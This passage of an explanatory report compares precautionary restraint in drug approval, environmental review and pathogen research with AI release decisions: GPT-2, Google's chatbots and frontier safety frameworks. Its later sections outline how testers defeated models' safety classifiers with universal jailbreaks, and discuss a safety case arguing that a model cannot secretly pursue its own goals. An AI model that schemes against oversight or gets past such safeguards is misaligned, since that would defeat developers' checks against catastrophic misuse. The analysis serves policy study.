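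Even the modest effects may be overstated. The British officers often said that a review had influenced them, but their summary reports on the projects did not show this influence. The American study depends on agencies' own explanations, and an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to write that it listened to the public. The study's summary also gives two conflicting figures for how often agencies switched to a new preferred option, 11% and 21 cases out of 104 (about 20%). On either figure, agencies switched plans much less often than they adjusted them.

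Australian ministers can veto projects but have refused few. Besides the 12 projects in the table, they rejected nine as "clearly unacceptable" before a full assessment. Guardian Australia's *Australia has denied environmental approval to just 18 projects since 2000* gives a refusal rate of 2.2%, probably because it left out projects still awaiting a decision, and found that 96.2% went ahead with conditions. The minister must weigh economic and social benefits as well as damage, so the minister can approve a project even when everyone agrees it is harmful.

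Project counts may miss a slower effect of required reviews, which is to change who works at an agency. An agency that has to study fish must hire fisheries scientists, who then argue within the agency for protecting fish. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) cites research that found this at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service.

NEPA gives nobody a veto on environmental grounds, so its influence depends on how much agencies have to study, how long they can take, and whether opponents can sue. The government has recently cut back all of these. In 2023 Congress set page limits and a two-year deadline for a full impact statement. Reviews had taken longer than that for a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects studied by Resources for the Future. In February 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was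 rescinding the rules that had governed reviews since 1978. Its replacement template limits which effects agencies should consider, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025). In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies, and ruled that regulators approving a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage.

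On 19 November 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would go further. It had not become law five days later, when *Senate Permitting Bill* (Johansson, 2026) reported on it. Supporters say that long reviews hold up power lines, mines and other projects. Critics cited in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) expect that shorter deadlines and narrower access to the courts will reduce scrutiny of environmental harm. Both sides could be right, because a review that can't forbid a project can still delay it, and the threat of delay gives opponents some bargaining power.

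### Pathogen experiments and the definition of danger

In 2011 two groups of virologists, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, found ways to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability are called gain-of-function research. They can help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, but an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

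The American government stopped funding some pathogen research in 2014, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review. The NIH and other funding agencies in the health department had to refer any proposal that met a certain definition to a committee of experts from across the government, which advised on whether to fund it.

The definition covered only pathogens likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make them seriously ill. The researchers also had to be making the pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, or working with a strain that someone had already enhanced. Surveillance and vaccine development were largely exempt. By early 2023 agencies had referred only three projects.

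The low number could mean that such work was rare, but it could also reflect how the funding agency screened proposals. The agency made the hardest judgement before the expert committee saw anything, because it had to predict whether an experiment would produce a pathogen that met the definition. The best-known example is a grant for research on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that the work fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect humans. In 2021 it told Congress that in one experiment, mice infected with a modified virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original. It also said that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the covid virus to have been its source.

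Whatever the danger of that experiment, the rule treated missing evidence in the opposite way from drug law. Kelsey could refuse thalidomide because nobody had shown that it was safe, while the proposal skipped the review because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people.

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement with a wider definition. By that September, the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025). The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later.

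The new U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research goes beyond review and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and for certain research abroad. Seven outcomes define the first category. They include making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines and recreating an extinct one, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The previous rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on the research's potential consequences, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

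Everyone involved, from the researchers to the funding agency, must now attest that a project is not in a banned category before it can proceed. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), also promises a review body independent of the agencies that fund the research. That would address the weakness of the 2017 system if the body can examine projects that researchers and funders have not flagged.

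The wider definition also has drawbacks. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A definition based on consequences is also harder to apply than a list, because scientists often run an experiment to learn its consequences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy sets up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not prohibit AI in hazardous projects. After four months, the policy has no outcomes to count.

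### Veto, burden of proof and scope

| | Veto | Burden of proof | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The FDA | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | Every new drug before sale |
| Environmental review under NEPA | None on environmental grounds | The agency must show that it studied the harm | Major federal actions, most of them briefly |
| Pathogen review from 2017 | The funding agency, with a committee's advice | In practice, someone had to expect danger before a review began | Health department funding within a narrow definition |
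| Pathogen policy of 2026 | Federal funders, bound by a ban | Researchers, institutions and funders must attest that the work is allowed | Federal funding, with a wider definition |

Drug approval is the strictest of these on all three points, and it stops the largest share of projects. The Australian minister can veto a project, but developers do not have to prove that it is harmless. The NIH could always refuse to fund an experiment, but the 2017 review failed because almost no experiments met the definition.

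The comparison cannot prove that these rules explain the whole difference. Drugs are easier to judge than dams, because a company can give a drug to some patients and a placebo to others, while a dam can't be tested this way. Governments also often want the dam built, whereas the FDA's staff do not sell the drugs they review. That independence may matter as much as their legal powers.

### Projects that nobody submits

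Defenders of these systems object that the number of refusals understates the systems' effect, because applicants drop or redesign weak projects before anyone can refuse them. This is clearly true of drugs. The Canadian regulator formally rejected only two of the 15 drugs it did not approve. Companies withdrew the other 13, 11 of them after the regulator had found deficiencies that would have prevented approval. Far more drugs never get that close. Sacks and colleagues cite an estimate that only one in six drugs that enter clinical trials wins FDA approval.

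Not all of those failures result from FDA restraint. A company may give up on a drug because it doesn't work, a competitor has a better one, or the company has run out of money. But before 1962 a company could legally sell a safe drug that did nothing, so the prospect of having to prove effectiveness must account for some of the decisions to stop.

Environmental reviews also influence projects early. For 31% of the projects in the British study, developers made all their changes before they published the assessment. Cashmore and colleagues report evidence that a good system deters developers from proposing obviously damaging schemes, but add that the effect is extremely difficult to measure. Resources for the Future could not have detected this deterrent effect because its sample contained only projects that completed the review.

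Deterrence is therefore real, but it is unlikely to make every system with a low refusal rate an effective restraint. A company that knows the FDA rejects half of new drugs at first has strong reason to abandon a doubtful one. A developer who expects approval with conditions has reason to improve the design, but much less reason to give up the site. Long reviews can also deter harmless projects if the developer cannot afford to wait.

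The three referrals for pathogen research are consistent with almost any amount of deterrence. Some scientists may have redesigned their experiments to avoid the committee, which would count as restraint, while others may have worded their proposals so that the same experiments fell outside the definition. Telling these apart would require the early drafts and the proposals that agencies decided not to refer. The attestations required since July 2026 could provide some of this evidence, if the government publishes them.

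## GPT-2 and the withheld chatbots, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce false or abusive text in bulk. It released the model in stages over nine months. Google soon built more powerful chatbots and kept them from the general public for about three years. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and less than four months later Google launched a rival that two of its reviewers had tried to stop.

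### What OpenAI feared

A language model predicts the next word of a text, and can write whole paragraphs by repeating this. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given an opening on a familiar topic such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable continuation about half the time, but it made strange mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

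OpenAI expected people to use such models for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. People could already do all of this by hand, so the danger was that the models would reduce the effort. Someone who needed only a few tries to get a usable article could publish far more of them.

OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work and said it was not sure the decision was right. It hoped to give the field time to discuss how to publish research that others might misuse.

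### Nine months of tests

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI staggered the GPT-2 releases to study each model before publishing a larger one. The last release came on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
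| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, who asked people to rate news stories that GPT-2 had written. In an earlier test, a person picked out the most readable stories, and 72% of readers in one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. For the scores in the table, they replaced the person with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away.

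OpenAI cited the small rise from 6.72, the score of the model it had published in August, to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. The rise from the May model's score was more than four times as large. Releasing a model in stages lets a developer learn as it goes, but it also makes each improvement look small.

In August OpenAI wrote that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. By November its best detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written, and the detector were equally accurate on both kinds, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 articles that people wrote.

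The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and found that it could generate consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It saw a few explicit plans to misuse GPT-2 but no actual misuse, and discussion of misuse had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion and that the people involved lacked the skill to do much. OpenAI could not tell from this monitoring what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

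In August, OpenAI said it would probably publish the full model within a few months unless its partners' findings or actual misuse gave it reason not to. By November, it knew that GPT-2's text was convincing, that extremists could adapt the model and that detection was unreliable. It released the full version anyway, citing the model's beneficial uses and the lack of strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had already published larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

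The original assessment very probably caused the delay, since AI researchers normally shared their models and OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to hold this one back. The later tests had less influence. They gave OpenAI more confidence in a release it already planned, and the unfavourable results did not delay it.

### Two students and $50,000 of computing

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published their own version of the full model. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, describes how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the texts they tried. Training it took about $50,000 of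 cloud computing, which Google provided.

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that withholding a model protects people only if it is hard to copy, and that they had just shown GPT-2 was not. They also argued that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. Their first argument was strong, because by then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Their second argument, which Grover's developers had already made, was weaker. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publishing a model also enables misuse and that detectors remain imperfect.

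Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he kept it private. But Gokaslan and Cohen's release was enough to end the restraint, because it gave the public a close substitute about six months into the nine that OpenAI withheld its own model. He Jiankui alone had similarly been enough to defeat the scientists' appeals on embryo editing.

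### Publicity or a rehearsal

Many academics objected from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) summed up their complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing efforts to reproduce its work, in a reaction collected by Packt Hub. Mark Riedl called the work good but said that withholding the model unnecessarily exaggerated how good it was.

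On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that false text had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to start considering misuse before releasing anything. OpenAI made a similar case, calling its decision to withhold the full model an experiment that might help with more powerful models later.

The critics were right that GPT-2 was easy to reproduce, and nobody showed that it did serious harm. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later said that it is hard to predict when harms will arrive and how severe they will be, and called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI systems more closely.

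The harm to open research was small and temporary. OpenAI kept its training data private, so Gokaslan and Cohen built a public equivalent. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is harder to settle. OpenAI did get attention, including, by its own account, from people interested in misuse. But a company that wanted only publicity would have had little need for nine months of monitoring and outside research.

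The defenders' claim that this was a useful rehearsal has the most support. Hugging Face and the developers of Grover also held back their larger models in 2019, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended staged release. It also describes a case where staged release failed. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it planned to publish the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

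### Meena and LaMDA

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*). The company said it would not release a demonstration for outside researchers because of the difficulty of "tackling safety and bias" (quoted in Clark, 2020). The team had wanted a limited release like OpenAI's. A former product manager told the Wall Street Journal that executives refused because Meena did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness (carried by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*).

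The team kept working and renamed the project LaMDA. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) tested models with 2 billion to 137 billion parameters. They paid people to judge whether each response was safe, for instance whether it avoided harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Among responses that made claims about the outside world, they also measured the percentage whose claims authoritative sources could support, which they called "groundedness".

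Google's researchers found that larger models held better conversations, but that size alone left them far behind people on safety and groundedness, so a fluent chatbot could still state falsehoods. The team then trained LaMDA on the human ratings, filtered out responses that looked unsafe and let the model consult a search system. These changes helped considerably, but LaMDA still scored below human level on both measures.

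Two of LaMDA's main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google in late 2021 because the company would not release the chatbot. In August 2022 Google gave some consumers access to a limited version. That November its research vice president, Zoubin Ghahramani, said it would not be responsible to let people generate material in bulk without controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later (Fortune, 2023).

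Google also had business reasons to wait. Executives worried about its reputation and search advertising. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for adverts than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer was harmful. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had pushed out as co-leader of its ethical AI team, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) that the company had simply lacked a strong enough incentive to risk its reputation. She added that people who warned of harm had never had much power there.

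### Four months after ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave Google that incentive. In December 2022 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk" (The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*). But the company was already changing course. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's review council for advanced technology had met to discuss the company's AI plans. Pichai declared a "code red", and Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten safety reviews. According to a slide presentation described in Deccan Herald, Google would hold some products to a lower standard, trying to curb hateful or false output instead of preventing it.

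Google scored its products in several categories before release. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report, describes a December meeting where Jen Gennai, who led the group that applied the company's AI principles, suggested that a fairness score of "80, 85 percent, or something" might now be enough. Products still had to reach 100% on child safety.

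In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. Employees who tested it reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its scuba diving tips were likely to cause serious injury or death. In a message viewed by nearly 7,000 people, one employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. She removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to people who spoke to the New York Times, whose report Communications Today carried as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She also said that, because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead. She passed the analysis to senior leaders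 in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch. In both accounts, the reviewers had no veto.

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the company used a waiting list and limited how much people could interact with the chatbot. Google therefore still showed some restraint, but it now limited public access instead of refusing it.

Improvements to the product might also explain part of the change, but they cannot explain all of it. Although Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, the reviewers still thought Bard was not ready, and managers were discussing lower standards within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, too soon for much technical progress.

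### What a rival's launch changes

Before ChatGPT, a faulty chatbot could have embarrassed Google, while waiting did it little harm beyond frustrating some researchers. After ChatGPT, the reviewers' finding that chatbots made false and dangerous statements had not changed, but Google might have lost users and part of its search business by waiting. Google's standards were also internal, so executives could lower them without breaking a public commitment of the kind that AI developers later made.

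Other companies behaved similarly. Microsoft's ethicists warned in 2022 that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation, but the company launched it in Bing, its search engine, in February 2023. The next month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things that could be fixed later. At Meta, employees urged the company to approve AI products faster.

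A rival's launch can also be a legitimate reason to reconsider withholding a model. If a spammer already has one good language model, a second adds little, so replication strengthened the case for releasing GPT-2. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because everyone who relies on it is at risk. Releasing Bard did no extra harm to people who would otherwise have received equally bad advice from ChatGPT, but Google could also reach people who had never used a chatbot and who trusted its search results.

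The rival, OpenAI, had itself withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Clearview had similarly undercut Google's decision to hold back face search, but it did not threaten Google's main business as ChatGPT did, and Google did not release a face-search product in response.

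## How AI developers tie test results to release decisions

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published rules stating which abilities, if found in testing, would require the company to add protections or hold a model back. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. To lower these standards, a company has to rewrite a public document. But worrying test results have mostly led to releases with extra safeguards, and the companies' own executives still make the decisions.

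### From a feared harm to a system card

The frameworks differ in detail, but most get from a feared harm to a release in about seven steps. For biological weapons, they work roughly like this:

1. Threat model: the developer describes how someone could use the model to cause harm. For example, a person with an undergraduate science degree might follow its advice to obtain a known pathogen and release it.
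2. Capability threshold: the developer names the level of ability at which this becomes realistic.
3. Evaluation: staff and outside experts test how much the model helps with the difficult steps.
4. Comparison: the developer judges whether the results reach the threshold.
5. Safeguards: if they do, or might, the developer adds protections against misuse and against theft of the model.
6. Decision: executives decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
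7. System card: the developer publishes the results and its reasoning.

The comparison is the weakest step because developers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they measure something easier and infer the risk from that. Exam-style questions about biology are quick to run but measure only what a model knows. An uplift trial is more realistic because it compares people who have the model with people who don't.

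### The trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The model's system card describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Experts graded the plans, and Anthropic calculated the uplift by dividing each assisted group's average score by the internet-only group's average.

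| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the added risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would make it significant. Opus 4's measured uplift was just under 2.8 times. But the averages for Opus 4 and for the internet-only group each had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 times (if the true averages were 50% and 38%) to more than 6 times (if they were 76% and 12%). The trial therefore could not show whether the model was above or below either threshold. Even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the internet-only group's, which limited the uplift the trial could measure.

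Based on this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it never said the model had. It released Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block dangerous material. They also include stronger security against theft of the model.

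Kelsey had treated missing evidence the same way when she reviewed thalidomide, but she could keep the drug off the market, while Anthropic's rule required only better protections.

There is good evidence that the test result changed what Anthropic did. It released Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, after a lower score, with only its ordinary protections. Anthropic faced the same competitors in both cases, so the difference in measured ability most likely explains the difference in protections. Anthropic had also described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, months before the result. In its own assessment, Anthropic (2026) credits the rules with pushing it to develop better classifiers.

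Anthropic could also change the requirement it was about to meet without outside approval. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, the company amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been.

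On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which the company's framework defined as giving a novice enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and added automated monitors and procedures for suspending accounts.

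### What crossing a threshold requires

| Company and policy | Threshold | Requirement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making biological or chemical weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
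| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A "critical capability level" | A safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, before general availability | A company governance body |

Under these rules, a developer can release a dangerous model unless it judges the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's framework also has a higher level, "Critical", which requires safeguards while the company is still developing the model.

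The requirements become less definite as the feared abilities become more extreme. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. If developers normally increase the effective scale of their models ninefold in a year, they would instead increase it 81-fold (9 × 9).

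At that point, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of its AI development, study its models' behaviour more systematically, pursue ambitious security research and publish reports for outside review. It says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further than its own plans. They include security strong enough that well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or tamper with a model.

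### How many releases changed

Companies announce the models they release but have little reason to announce those they abandon, so any count is a minimum. Four cases from 2025 and early 2026 have a documented connection to a threshold:

| Release | Finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the biological threshold | Release with ASL-3 protections |
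| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI treated the system as High | Release with added safeguards |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss models, August 2025 | Below High after extra tests | Delay of about three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Below the threshold for automating junior research, though hard to be sure | Release with a published report on sabotage risk |

Thresholds therefore made two of these releases conditional, contributed to the delay of one and added a report to another, but blocked none. Later models with similar abilities also received the new protections, so more than two releases were conditional in total. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and held back Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, respectively.

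The delay of gpt-oss is the least certain of these effects. In July 2025, OpenAI said it needed time for more safety tests. There was good reason to test first, since anyone would be able to download the model's weights and nobody could recall them. But the only evidence that testing caused the delay is the company's public statements, and developers also miss release dates for ordinary reasons.

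A conditional release reduces risk only to the extent that its safeguards work. In late 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described attempts to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. Expert testers went from needing minutes to needing several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, but they could still get past every system's safeguards to some degree. Several hours of work may stop a casual user, but it would hardly deter someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

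### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Google informally lowered its standards after a competitor's launch. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its rules that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In its framework of the same year, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on what other developers did.

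The argument resembles the one for releasing GPT-2 after others had copied it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that if companies measure risk relative to competitors, their standards could weaken together. One company might loosen its rules because a rival has weaker ones, and a third might then compare itself with both. Each change can look small while the total risk grows. OpenAI's promise to check the overall risk addresses this problem, but OpenAI would do the checking itself.

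Anthropic's policy also had an exception, which Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, trace to a narrow clause in the 2023 version about an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened the clause, allowing Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) nevertheless introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, and many readers took that as a binding promise to pause.

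The third version, of 24 February 2026, removed that language. It separated the protections Anthropic would provide regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously committed to some of the recommended protections itself, such as security against theft by governments.

One reason Anthropic gave was that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do leading safety research. Another was that no company could meet some of the highest standards by itself. For instance, the research organisation RAND had reported that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Governments had also been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped.

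The other reason was that the thresholds were less clear than Anthropic had expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The uncertainty was enough to justify safeguards within the company, but the evidence was too weak to persuade other developers or governments.

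Williams and Freund add that when crossing a threshold brings burdensome obligations, a company has an incentive not to admit it has crossed it. Anthropic's old policy had such a threshold. If a model could automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but conceded that the judgement was becoming harder to make and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covered some of what the threshold would have required, but outsiders had to trust the company's judgement that the model had not crossed it.

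Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's new policy, then came to view it more favourably. They prefer honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and they value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess its models' overall risk every three to six months and explain why the benefits justify it. The existing ASL-3 protections also stayed in place. They mainly object that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than disclosing the danger in a report. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

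Anthropic still promises to delay, but only if it has, or will soon have, a model that reaches the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. A company with a secure lead loses the least by waiting, so the promise applies when it is easiest to keep. It does not cover a close race, when the pressure to release is strongest. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances too, but it has not committed to doing so.

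### What outsiders can verify

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another.

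All twelve poorly defined how much risk they would accept, using words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who could veto a release. At least half had no documented role resembling an executive in charge of risk.

These scores have limits. One of the study's authors led the earlier work that produced the benchmark, and its standards come from industries that developed them over decades, while AI is a young industry. Stelling and colleagues also rated the promises in the documents, so a cautious company with a vague policy would score badly. The findings are still relevant to restraint, because nobody can tell whether a company has broken a promise if the wording is too vague.

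A good safety document may also have no clear connection to a release decision. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company reasoned that a model would need both excellent stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of them. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

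The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers. Neither incident required stealth, and the reviewers concluded that a model with access to important systems might not need it either. Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a model could carry out a deliberate plan unnoticed, but they do weaken DeepMind's claim. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had answers to some of their questions. They could examine the argument only because DeepMind had chosen to publish it.

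System cards also leave out information that readers need to judge a safeguard. Testing a model without safeguards shows what someone could get from it by stealing or jailbreaking it, while testing it with safeguards shows what ordinary users could get. Bowen and colleagues argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that either result alone can mislead, and found that companies rarely evaluated both versions. If a card reports only that the model refuses dangerous requests with safeguards in place, readers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking access to it.

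### Abilities that the tests miss

An evaluation measures what a model does in testing, which may be less than it can do. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. Testers might let the model reason in writing before it answers, give it software tools, or ask for many answers and keep the best one. Asking for many answers can make a large difference. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would look weak in a single attempt, but would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone who can recognise a correct answer would get most of that benefit.

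In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including written reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and began to track the gaps. Anthropic also had not designed its tests in one area to provide the safety margin mentioned in its policy, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. It said it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these problems, but it did so after it had used the tests.

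Outside testers often have even less opportunity to find a model's full abilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testing company Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Outside testers usually see only a model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. If they could also examine its internal workings or train it further, they could find abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal.

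Charnock and colleagues accept that wider access could leak trade secrets or help an attacker, but they think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure document rooms. More time would also reduce false alarms, because testers could repeat a surprising result before reporting it.

### Models that suspect a test

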